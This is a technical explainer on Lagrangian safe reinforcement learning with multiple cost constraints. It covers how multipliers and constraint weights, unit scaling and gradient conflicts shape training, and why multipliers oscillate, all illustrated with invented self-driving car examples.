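# Uniform and adaptive weights for several safety constraints in Lagrangian reinforcement learning

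## How the Lagrangian method trains one policy under several cost limits

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions by trial and error. The program receives a number called the reward after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that earn more. In safe reinforcement learning, the designer also defines one or more costs, such as collisions or time spent off the road, and the trained program must keep each cost below a chosen limit. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most widely used way of doing this is the Lagrange multiplier method. It multiplies each cost by an adjustable number, called a multiplier, subtracts the resulting penalties from the reward, and raises a multiplier while the program breaks the corresponding limit. When there are several limits, each has its own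 multiplier, and the default is to add up the penalties with equal weight. Newer methods change those weights during training.

### A car with three limits

Take a car learning to drive in a simulator. At every time step it observes the road and its own speed, then steers and accelerates or brakes. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The car earns reward for progress along its route, and the *return* $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect under that policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

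$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Progress alone would produce a reckless driver. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a driving scene with three costs: one for leaving the lane, one for collisions, and one for driving so slowly that the car holds up traffic. Each cost has its own expected discounted total, the *cost return* $J_{c_i}(\pi)$, and its own limit $d_i$. A sequential decision problem with a reward and one or more such limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Training under $N$ limits then means solving

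$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The limits in this CMDP apply to expected total costs, so a car can meet its collision limit on average and still crash on a particular trip. These constraints are therefore weaker than requiring safety at every step.

A designer can directly state a safety limit such as "at most one collision per hundred trips". The alternative is to fix a penalty for each collision in advance and train on reward minus penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gave two reasons against this. First, designers can't work out the right penalty from the desired safety level before training. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe policy, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety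 during training, even if the final policy is safe.

The Lagrangian method keeps the limits and lets training find the prices. It gives constraint $i$ a *multiplier* $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and forms the function

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\big),$$

which the policy should make as large as possible and the multipliers as small as possible. If the car breaks a limit, the bracket is positive, and a growing multiplier can push the value down without bound. If the car has slack, the bracket is negative and the lowest value comes from setting that multiplier to zero. So a policy that scores well against the worst-case multipliers has to respect every limit.

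Adding the costs into one sum with one limit and one multiplier is simpler but constrains the policy less, because a car could collide more often and still meet the limit by keeping to its lane unusually well. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use one multiplier per traffic rule in their driving algorithm, but their convergence theorem covers a single weighted sum of the costs, so it gives no guarantee about each rule separately.

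### One round of training

The standard algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag), which combines the multipliers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method that keeps each policy update small. Ray and colleagues included it among the baselines for Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks. They found that the Lagrangian baselines did better on these tasks than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that recalculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium with making PPO-Lagrangian popular, and notes that it needs only small changes to an existing PPO program.

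At the start of each round, the car drives a batch of trips under its current policy, and the program records every observation, action, reward and cost. The program then averages the recorded costs to estimate each $J_{c_i}$.

Next the program works out which actions helped. It keeps one network $V_r$ that predicts future reward from a given state, and similar networks for the costs. After each step it compares the prediction with what followed. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025), a driving application, writes out the usual calculation:

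$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_r(s_{t+1}) - V_r(s_t), \qquad A^r_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma \beta)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The number $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, and the *advantage* $A^r_t$ sums these errors from step $t$ onward, giving later ones less weight. The decay factor $\beta$ is usually written $\lambda$ in the literature, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multipliers. Replacing $r$ with $c_i$ in the same formula gives the cost advantage $A^{c_i}_t$. A positive advantage means the action led to more reward, or more cost, than the policy's average in that state.

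The program then merges these numbers into one signal, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$A^{\text{mix}}_t = A^r_t - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i A^{c_i}_t,$$

and PPO makes actions with a positive mixed advantage more likely and the others less likely. It does so over several passes through the same data. To keep the new policy near the one that gathered the data, PPO tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. Some versions, such as the one Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, build on, compute separate clipped objectives for reward and cost and stop the passes early once the policy has moved too far.

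Last come the multipliers. Each one moves by its own violation, and the program cuts it off at zero:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda (J_{c_i} - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is the *dual step size*. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the limits be 1 for collisions, 10 for lane departures and 20 for slow driving, and let the latest batch come in at 3, 12 and 5. With a dual step size of 0.05, multipliers of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The last of these would have gone to −0.65 without the cut-off. Slow driving now has no influence on the policy at all, and will have none until the car breaks that limit. The collision and lane multipliers rose by the same 0.1, although the car had tripled one limit and exceeded the other by a fifth, because the update counts violations in the raw units of each cost.

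Software implementations depart from the formula in small ways that affect how the multiplier changes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a variant built on the OmniSafe library that updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the violation, so large and small overshoots change the multiplier by the same amount. That variant also updates the multiplier before the policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues update it afterwards. In every version, the multiplier responds to costs that the car has already incurred, and it tends to oscillate and overshoot, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* notes.

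### What holds where training comes to rest

Suppose the policy and the multipliers both stop moving, and ignore sampling noise. The result then satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order test for a constrained optimum:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r = \sum_{i} \lambda_i \nabla_\theta J_{c_i}, \qquad J_{c_i} \le d_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i (J_{c_i} - d_i) = 0.$$

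The equation on the left means that any small change to the network that would increase reward also increases the sum of the costs, weighted by their multipliers, by the same amount. The two inequalities require the car to stay within every limit and every multiplier to be zero or positive. The final equation, called complementary slackness, requires each cost either to equal its limit or to have a multiplier of zero. All of these conditions follow from the update rules. A multiplier stops changing only if its cost equals the limit, or if the multiplier is already zero and the cost is below the limit.

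A KKT point need not be the best policy. In a problem as irregular as neural-network training, it may be only a local optimum, or not even that. Practical guarantees are weaker still. Belouadah and colleagues show that their method approaches a point where the conditions hold up to a small error $\varepsilon$, but their version of the last condition counts only violations. A positive multiplier on a limit with plenty of slack would therefore satisfy their version, although it violates complementary slackness.

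At a true optimum the multiplier has a concrete meaning. Let $P(d)$ be the best return that any policy can reach under the limits $d = (d_1, \dots, d_N)$. Where $P$ is smooth,

$$\lambda_i^\star = \frac{\partial P}{\partial d_i},$$

the reward gained per unit of loosened limit. If the lane multiplier settles at 0.3, raising the lane limit from 10 to 11 should buy roughly 0.3 more reward. A multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit would buy nothing. Halfway through training the number has no such reading. It is then a running total of past violations, cut off at zero, and it depends on the step size and the starting value as well as on the task.

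### Whether the prices can solve the original problem

Replacing limits with penalties could in principle change the best achievable value. For fixed multipliers, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any policy reaches. This is always at least $P^\star$, the best return under the limits, because the penalty terms cannot lower the score of a policy that meets every limit. The *dual problem* is to choose multipliers that make $D(\lambda)$ as small as possible, and the training loop above is a rough method for solving it. The difference between that smallest value $D^\star$ and $P^\star$ is the *duality gap*. It is often positive in non-convex problems, and reinforcement learning is non-convex.

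Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that here the gap is nevertheless zero. They need bounded rewards and costs, and Slater's condition: some policy must meet every limit with room to spare. The argument turns on how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Returns and cost returns are linear in those frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex set. So for any two policies there is a third whose reward and costs all lie exactly halfway between theirs. That makes the best achievable return a concave function of the limits, and a classical theorem then closes the gap. With unrestricted policies, good multipliers exist and the dual problem of finding them is convex, with only $N$ unknowns. (The result assumes a known kind of world. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain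 Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example where the gap reopens once the policy has to withstand a range of possible transition probabilities.)

A neural network is not an unrestricted policy, and the halfway policy may lie outside what it can represent. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the dual value falls short of $P^\star$ by at most

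$$\big(B_{0} + \lVert \lambda_\varepsilon^\star \rVert_1 B\big)\, \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the constraint signals, and $\lambda_\varepsilon^\star$ holds the optimal multipliers of a slightly tightened problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the last factor multiplies the approximation error by 100. The multipliers enter as a sum over constraints, so the bound gets looser as more limits carry a substantial price.

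The condition on $\varepsilon$ is strong, and according to the paper, most networks in use do not meet it. They typically output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A single bell curve cannot represent a policy that steers a car to the left of an obstacle half the time and to the right half the time, because the curve's mean would steer the car straight at the obstacle.

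A second assumption is that the training algorithm nearly maximises $\mathcal{L}$ for each setting of the multipliers, but PPO-Lagrangian makes only a limited policy update before the multipliers change again. Paternain and colleagues compared exact and approximate maximisation on a small grid where an agent had to reach its goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they maximised exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and by their theory it should only come near zero. Coarser policies left a larger gap, and with the coarsest the agent never learned the task. Zhang and colleagues analyse PPO's approximations directly, but their bound on the average policy gradient includes a term that depends on the largest gradient and does not shrink with longer training,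 even without noise.

Even with a better network, the optimal multipliers may not single out the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same four researchers, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in a third region between them. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at each point solves the task. The optimal multipliers are both 1, but at those values every region gives the same reward, so all policies score equally, including one that stays in the first region forever. If the multipliers shift slightly, the best policy for them may neglect a region altogether. The researchers prove that an agent that keeps adjusting its multipliers while it acts will meet the requirements over time, with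 close to the best reward. They also show that stopping the process and keeping the current policy, as PPO-Lagrangian users normally do, does not work in general. The zero-gap theorem therefore does not guarantee that the final network solves the task, though it is unclear how often this causes problems in practice.

### The general update, and how two costs relate

Written as one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the policy update is

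$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \Big( \nabla_\theta J_r - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta J_{c_i} \Big).$$

Yao and colleagues introduced this form, with the signs reversed, to compare methods for handling several constraints. The new symbol $w_i \ge 0$ is the *constraint weight*, which is normally 1, and the product $w_i \lambda_i$ is the *effective coefficient* on constraint $i$. Changing $w_i$ immediately changes how strongly the policy responds to that constraint's cost, but the multiplier $\lambda_i$ still updates according to the measured violation.

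Methods that adapt the weights often use two properties of the cost gradients. One is the gradient's length, or *norm*, $\lVert \nabla_\theta J_{c_i} \rVert$, which measures the constraint's *sensitivity*. To first order, a parameter step of length $s$ changes the cost by at most $s$ times this norm.

The other is the angle between two gradients, usually expressed as the *cosine similarity*

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_{c_i} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{c_j}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta J_{c_i} \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_\theta J_{c_j} \rVert}.$$

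The cosine similarity of two gradients runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones, and does not depend on the gradients' lengths. Yao and colleagues use it to sort pairs of constraints, with thresholds that the user picks. A pair is *conflicting* if the similarity is at or below $-\sigma$, *redundant* if it is at or above $\kappa$, and *independent* if it lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ (here $\eta$ is a threshold, not the learning rate). In the driving situation they imagine, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping and the minimum speed conflict.

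Two redundant constraints can still have very different limits, so that the car meets one and breaks the other, and deleting either could change the solution. Two constraints conflict when a small step in the direction that lowers one cost fastest would raise the other, but a policy that satisfies both may still exist some distance away. If one of the two multipliers is zero, the conflict has no effect on the update.

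More importantly, the labels describe a pair of constraints *at one policy*, so they can change during training. A toy car with two parameters, strength of steering correction and cruising speed, shows this. For a fast car, let the gradients be (−1, 2) for the lane cost, (−1, 3) for collisions and (0, −0.5) for slow driving. More speed means more lane departures and crashes, and the low-speed cost is nearly flat because the car seldom comes near the minimum speed. Now suppose training slows the car to a crawl. Speed no longer affects lane keeping, and other vehicles start hitting the car from behind, so going faster would reduce collisions. The gradients might become (−2, 0), (−1, −2) and (0, −2). With $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ at 0.8 and the independence threshold at 0.2, the labels are as follows.

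| Pair of costs | Fast car | Slow car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane and collision | 0.99, redundant | 0.45, none of the three |
| Lane and low speed | −0.89, conflicting | 0, independent |
| Collision and low speed | −0.95, conflicting | 0.89, redundant |

The costs and limits are the same in both columns, but the change in policy has also made the low-speed gradient four times as long. A weighting rule tuned to the fast car would be wrong for the slow one, so a method that relies on these measurements has to repeat them during training, each time from a finite and noisy batch of trips.

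## What equal weights do, and what changing a weight changes

Researchers have objected to two ways of treating constraints alike. One is to set every constraint weight $w_i$ to 1, so that only the multipliers distinguish the constraints. Yao and colleagues call such a method "vanilla". The other is to penalise a violation in the same way whether the cost is steep or flat at the current policy, and Belouadah and colleagues object that existing methods do this.

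A policy with two parameters shows the difference. Write $g_i$ for the cost gradient $\nabla_\theta J_{c_i}$, and take the invented values $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 0.5)$. One cost is steep, with a gradient of length 4, and the other is flat, with a length of about 0.71. Suppose each cost is one unit over its limit. To first order, the shortest way back to a limit is the violation divided by the gradient's length, which gives 0.25 for the steep cost and 1.41 for the flat one. With both multipliers and both weights at 1, the penalties push the parameters by $4\eta$ and $0.71\eta$. The flat cost has almost six times as far to go and gets less than a fifth of the push. (Calculations that name no source, here and below, are the text's own.)

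Equal coefficients can have very unequal effects, and choosing different coefficients doesn't necessarily account for the steepness of each constraint. If a designer fixes a weight of 1 for collisions and 3 for lane keeping, the weights are not uniform, but they don't change with the gradients.

### Why the default weight is 1

Uniform weighting follows from the Lagrangian. In the gradient of $J_r - \sum_i \lambda_i (J_{c_i} - d_i)$ with respect to $\theta$, each cost gradient is multiplied only by $\lambda_i$. Any other weight is an addition to the method that the designer has to choose and justify.

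The multipliers are already adaptive weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should state hard requirements as constraints instead of adding penalties with fixed coefficients. They point out that fixed penalties are the Lagrangian method with a dual step size of zero, so the coefficients keep their starting values. Fixed coefficients are especially hard to choose when there are several constraints, because the designer has to set them jointly and the costs may have different units.

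Researchers compared fixed penalties with the Lagrangian method on a classifier whose average predicted probability for a certain class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes. None of the coefficients brought the classifier within a percentage point of the target, although the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. Fifteen of the 20 dual step sizes succeeded, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly for the length of training. This was supervised learning with a single constraint, so it is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning with several.

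Yao and colleagues write that the default, averaging the constraint gradients, should in principle lead to the optimal policy even with several constraints. They object to what happens before then, while the agent is still learning from its own experience.

New work still uses the plain sum. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, train teams of agents that share a constraint, such as keeping a package that they push together away from obstacles. An agent can also have constraints of its own, such as its own clearance from obstacles. In slightly simplified notation, the appendix gives each agent the training signal

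$$\mathcal{N}\Big(A^r_t - \lambda A^{c}_t - \sum_j \lambda_j A^{c_j}_t\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $A^c_t$ belong to the shared constraint and the sum runs over the agent's own constraints. There is no extra weight on any of them. The operation $\mathcal{N}$ normalises the signal after the addition, so it rescales all the terms by the same factor and leaves the balance between them alone. (The paper also compares "uniform" with adaptive weights, but those divide the blame for a shared violation among the agents.) The three benchmarks in its main results each involve a single shared constraint, so they don't test how well the sum works with several. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid control problems, likewise defines its PPO-Lagrangian baselines with one multiplier per constraint and an unweighted sum.

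### A fixed weight is a dual step size

Suppose a designer does choose weights, keeps them positive and never changes them. Let $\mu_i = w_i \lambda_i$ be the effective coefficient on constraint $i$. Multiplying both sides of the multiplier's update by $w_i$ gives

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + w_i \eta_\lambda (J_{c_i} - d_i)\big).$$

The policy update depends on $\lambda_i$ only through $\mu_i$. The weighted method is therefore the unweighted method with multipliers $\mu_i$, each with a dual step size of $w_i \eta_\lambda$ and a starting value $w_i$ times as large. Given the same random numbers, both versions produce the same sequence of policies. This also holds when Adam updates the multipliers, with $w_i$ multiplying Adam's learning rate.

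When training converges, the ordinary KKT conditions hold with $\mu_i$, the product of the weight and $\lambda_i$, in place of $\lambda_i$. A fixed positive weight therefore cannot add, remove or shift a KKT point, but it does change how to read the multiplier. If loosening the lane limit by one unit would raise the reward by 0.3 and the lane weight is 2, then $\lambda_i$ settles at 0.15, and only its product with the weight gives the increase in reward.

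Ramirez and colleagues write that the dual step size affects how well training solves the problem but doesn't change the problem itself. Their sweep over dual step sizes was in effect a sweep over fixed weights, and training reached the target on that classifier with a wide range of weights.

In other tasks, the outcome depends more on how the multiplier is updated. Zheng and colleagues ran a traffic-control task with one limit, on the number of vehicles in a central zone. In a version of their algorithm that attributes congestion equally to all agents, they replaced fixed-step multiplier updates with Adam. Time above the limit, as a share of the time under an unconstrained algorithm, rose from 0.5% to 100%. The constraint and its KKT points were the same in both runs, but only the fixed-step updates enforced the limit within the training budget.

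SafeDiSTL also uses a fixed weight in effect, because it multiplies the costs by a constant before estimating the advantages but updates the shared multiplier from the unscaled cost. By the argument above, a larger constant has the same effect as a larger dual step size. This equivalence can fail because the multipliers have a maximum value, which is 2 for the agents' own constraints in some of the tasks. If enforcing a limit requires a penalty coefficient larger than the constant times that maximum, the penalty never gets strong enough, so even a fixed weight can determine whether the final policy is safe.

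Solvers for linear programs, where the objective and all the constraints are linear, routinely rescale constraints. *PDLP* (2025), which presents one such solver, calls this a popular heuristic for faster convergence. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (2026) describes multiplying each constraint and its limit by a positive number to even out the lengths of the coefficient rows, which are the constraints' gradients. The rescaling doesn't change the set of allowed solutions, but it improves the conditioning of the dual problem, so the multipliers can settle at more similar speeds.

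According to the report, this rescaling should work well when different rows are only weakly correlated. The speeds depend on the matrix of dot products between rows, and rescaling changes the rows' lengths but not the angles between them. For $g_1$ and $g_2$ above, the ratio of that matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is about 66. Scaling both gradients to length 1 reduces the ratio to about 6, and the remaining imbalance comes from the angle between them. A linear program has the same gradients everywhere, so its solver can rescale once at the start, whereas the gradients of a neural-network policy change as it learns.

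A fixed weight also doesn't help when the basic method fails at every step size, because the weight only changes the dual step size. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. Plain alternating updates of $x$ and the multiplier don't converge on this problem at any step size. To reach the solution, the researchers had to change the form of the multiplier update so that it added enough damping.

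### When a weight is more than a step size

If a constraint's weight stays at zero, the constraint has no effect on the policy. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds its limit, but $w_i \lambda_i$ remains zero, so the policy can converge while still violating the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution meets the constraint, but here it would only mean that the program never applied the penalty.

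A weight of zero does less harm when it is temporary. If a program picks one constraint at random in each round, every weight is zero in most rounds but positive on average. A program that always picks the constraint with the largest violation can give another constraint zero weight for as long as the first exceeds its limit by more.

The equivalence also fails when weights change during training. Suppose a weight moves from $w_i$ to $w_i'$ while the multiplier stays positive. The new effective coefficient is

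$$\mu_i' = \frac{w_i'}{w_i}\,\mu_i + w_i' \eta_\lambda (J_{c_i} - d_i).$$

The ordinary update does not contain the factor $w_i'/w_i$. Halving a weight immediately halves the constraint's accumulated penalty coefficient, even if the car is breaking the limit as badly as before, and no dual step size has that effect.

If the weights are positive functions of the policy, a point where the policy and multipliers stop changing is still a KKT point, because the weights stop changing too. But training may no longer reach such a point. With weights that depend on $\theta$, the combined update is in general not the gradient of any single function, so a convergence proof for the Lagrangian doesn't automatically carry over. Noise also keeps weights computed from a fresh batch of trips changing even when the policy hardly does. The same difficulty arises in linear programming, which is a much simpler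 setting. *PDLP* describes a rule that rebalances the steps of the variables against those of the multipliers during the run, and reports having no proof that the method converges with it.

### The units of a cost act as a weight

Uniform weighting also depends on the scale of each cost, which designers may not think of as a weight. Multiplying one cost and its limit by the same positive number $k$, for instance by changing the unit of measurement, does not change which policies meet the limit or which policy is optimal. The multiplier at the optimum is divided by $k$, which exactly offsets the $k$-fold change in the cost's gradient.

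During training, however, the multiplier starts at zero and rises $k$ times as fast, because the violation is $k$ times as large. It also multiplies a gradient that is $k$ times as long, so the penalty force $\lambda_i g_i$ builds up $k^2$ times as fast.

Suppose a car is limited to one collision per hundred trips and currently has three. If the designer counts collisions per trip, the violation is 0.02, and a dual step size of 0.05 adds 0.001 to the multiplier. Counting per hundred trips makes the violation 2, which adds 0.1 to the multiplier, and also makes the constraint's gradient 100 times as large. The same batch of trips therefore adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty's gradient. Collisions might go almost unpenalized for most of training if they are counted per trip, while a few bad batches could make the penalty overwhelm the reward if they are counted per hundred.

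The factor of $k^2$ applies to the early build-up, before the policy has responded. If the multiplier starts at a fixed positive value instead of zero, the initial push changes only by a factor of $k$. Apart from that starting value, changing the units is equivalent to using a fixed weight of $k^2$ in the old units. Setting every weight to 1 is therefore not neutral, because weights that are equal in one set of units are unequal in another.

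*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* analyzes the related case of rescaling the reward. Multiplying all rewards by $\rho$ leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the optimal multiplier by $\rho$. To keep the learning behavior the same, the designer also has to scale the multiplier's starting value and every gain in its update rule by $\rho$.

The paper's remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by $\lVert \nabla_\theta J_r \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$, so that reward and cost contribute equally to the size of the update when the multiplier is 1. In a test on a simulated robot task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, the learning curves differed dramatically without the correction but were nearly identical with it.

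That experiment had one cost and varied only the reward. If it had varied the units of the cost, the correction would have removed only one of the two factors of $k$. The push for a given multiplier would no longer have depended on the units, but the multiplier would still have risen $k$ times as fast.

In one configuration of SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues remove the other factor by dividing the violation by the limit before updating the multiplier. For the car with three limits, the plain rule raised the collision and lane multipliers by 0.1 each, while the relative rule raises them by 0.1 and 0.01. Dividing by the limit is equivalent to a fixed weight of $1/d_i$. It only works for a positive limit, so a designer who wants no collisions at all, and therefore sets that limit to zero, needs another scale. The gradient still has its factor of $k$, so the whole build-up would be independent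 of units only if both remedies were used together.

A weight of $1/\lVert g_i \rVert^2$ would cancel both factors, which is an argument for using it. Belouadah and colleagues use this weight, but they apply it to an extra correction that acts only during a violation, not to the multiplier itself.

### How reweighting can move the harm

A weight that corrects for units or steepness can still make one constraint worse. The earlier gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 0.5)$ have a cosine similarity of about −0.71. With both multipliers set to 1 and the reward left out for now, the policy moves by $-\eta(w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2)$. To first order, each cost changes by the dot product of that step with its own gradient.

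| Weights | Weighted sum of gradients | Change in steep cost | Change in flat cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1 and 1) | (3.5, 0.5) | −14η | +1.5η |
| 1/norm² (0.0625 and 2) | (−0.75, 1) | +3η | −0.875η |
| 1/norm (0.25 and 1.41) | (0.29, 0.71) | −1.17η | −0.21η |

With equal weights, the steep cost dominates and the flat cost rises. Inverse-square weights reduce the flat cost but increase the steep one. If the steep cost counts collisions and the flat cost counts slow driving, the reweighted car drives a little faster but crashes more, so someone who checked only slow driving would conclude that the reweighting had worked.

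The outcome depends on how strongly the two penalties push relative to each other. Let

$$r = \frac{w_2 \lambda_2 \lVert g_2 \rVert}{w_1 \lambda_1 \lVert g_1 \rVert}.$$

When the gradients of two costs conflict with cosine similarity $-c$, both costs fall only if $r$ is between $c$ and $1/c$, here 0.71 to 1.41. Equal weights give 0.18, which is too low for the flat cost to fall, and inverse-square weights give 5.7, which is far above the range. Dividing by the norm gives exactly 1, which is within it. The range narrows as the gradients get closer to opposite, and it is empty when they are exactly opposite.

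The multipliers can bring $r$ into the range without any weights. If the flat cost's multiplier rises to 5 while the other stays at 1, the plain sum changes the costs by $-6\eta$ and $-0.5\eta$. Reweighting would do this sooner, since the multiplier takes several rounds to rise. A first-order increase in a cost also isn't always harmful, because a cost well below its limit can rise without exceeding it, and holding it down may reduce reward.

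Weights that lower both costs may lower the more urgent one slowly. The 1/norm weights reduce the steep cost by $1.17\eta$, compared with $14\eta$ for equal weights. Part of the difference comes from a shorter step, but even at the same step length the reduction would be only about $5.4\eta$. This could be worse than using equal weights for a car that is far over its collision limit and barely over its slow-driving limit.

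### What scaling gradients to unit length guarantees

The third row of the table is an instance of a general result for two gradients. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the gradients scaled to length 1. A step along $-(u_1 + u_2)$ changes cost $i$ by

$$-\eta \lVert g_i \rVert \,(1 + u_1 \cdot u_2),$$

which is negative unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) gives the underlying identity for neural networks trained to satisfy physical equations, where several error terms compete much as costs do here. It shows that the summed direction has the same projection on both unit gradients.

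In a Lagrangian method, the guarantee requires the two multipliers to be close. With multipliers of 1 and 2, the 1/norm weights give $r = 2$, and the steep cost rises by about $1.66\eta$. Scaling each gradient to unit length after multiplying it by $\lambda_i$ restores the guarantee but makes the multipliers useless, because any positive $\lambda_i$ cancels out. A constraint that the car has violated for a thousand rounds would affect the update no more than one it has only just broken. The policy could then converge only where the reward gradient equals the sum of the unit gradients, and the costs generally don't meet their limits there.

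*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proposes a less crude way to avoid conflict between gradients. It combines them into an update that never opposes any of them, while still giving a longer gradient proportionally more influence.

With three or more constraints, a step against the sum of the unit gradients can raise one of the costs even when all the multipliers are equal. Suppose the designer measures the steep cost's hazard twice, which adds a third cost whose gradient is also $(4, 0)$. The unit gradients then add up to about $(1.29, 0.71)$, and a step against that sum lowers both steep costs by $5.17\eta$ but raises the flat one by $0.29\eta$. *Conflict-Aware Harmonized Rotational Gradient for Multiscale Kinetic Regimes* (2026) describes the same weakness in a method that averages unit gradients, where a gradient in the minority can end up opposed to the average.

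*ConFIG* (2024) instead constructs a direction with an equal positive projection on every unit gradient, when one exists. None exists for three unit gradients spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. These gradients sum to zero, so to first order, any step with a component in that plane raises at least one cost, and any other step leaves all three unchanged.

Once the reward gradient is included, the guarantee fails even for two constraints. If the reward gradient is $(2, 0)$, reward increases in the same direction as the steep cost. With 1/norm weights the full step is then $\eta(1.71, -0.71)$, and the steep cost rises by $6.83\eta$. With equal weights the steep cost would have fallen by $6\eta$ and the flat cost would have risen by $0.5\eta$. Scaling reduces the size of the steep cost's term in the step from 4 to 1 but leaves the reward's term at 2, so weights meant to balance the constraints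 against each other also weaken one of them relative to the reward. The multiplier can compensate over later rounds if the cost stays above its limit.

The optimiser can also alter the direction. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) points out that Adam can turn a step that conflicts with no gradient into one that does. Adam mixes in earlier gradients, which may have conflicted, and rescales each parameter's step separately. In the two-parameter example, the 1/norm weights give a combined gradient of $(0.29, 0.71)$, which lowers both costs only because the second parameter moves more than twice as far as the first. Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, so to first order the flat cost doesn't fall.

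## Why multipliers oscillate even with one constraint

The multiplier is itself an adaptive weight, so tasks with a single cost show what can go wrong with adaptive weighting when no other constraints or extra weights are involved.

### One cycle of cost, multiplier and reward

In an invented example, a car's only parameter is its cruising speed. Each unit of speed adds one unit of reward and one unit of collision cost, the cost limit is 10, and the policy's learning rate is 1. In each round, the reward raises the speed by 1 and the penalty lowers it by the multiplier $\lambda$, so the speed holds steady when $\lambda = 1$. The dual step size is 0.04, and $\lambda$ is still zero when the cost reaches the limit. Treating the rounds as continuous time gives the following cycle.

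| Round | Cost (and reward) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, rising | 0 |
| 8 | 15, the highest point | 1, rising |
| 16 | 10, falling | 2, the highest point |
| 24 | 5, the lowest point | 1, falling |
| 31 | 10, rising | 0 |

The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it starts too small. The cost keeps rising until round 8, when the sum is large enough to balance the reward. By round 16 the violation is over, but the sum has only just stopped growing. The penalty is then twice as strong as needed and drives the speed down to half of what the limit allows. The car loses reward until enough slack accumulates to bring the multiplier back down.

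The cost averages exactly 10 over a whole cycle. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the car meets its limit, although it breaks the limit half the time.

Quadrupling the dual step size halves both the size of the swings and the length of the cycle, but it doesn't make them die out. For that, the system needs damping. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, published in 2020, builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that the policy and multiplier together behave like a forced oscillator. In the notation used here, with a policy learning rate of 1,

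$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \eta_\lambda (J_c - d)\,\nabla_\theta J_c = 0, \qquad A = \lambda \nabla^2_\theta J_c - \nabla^2_\theta J_r,$$

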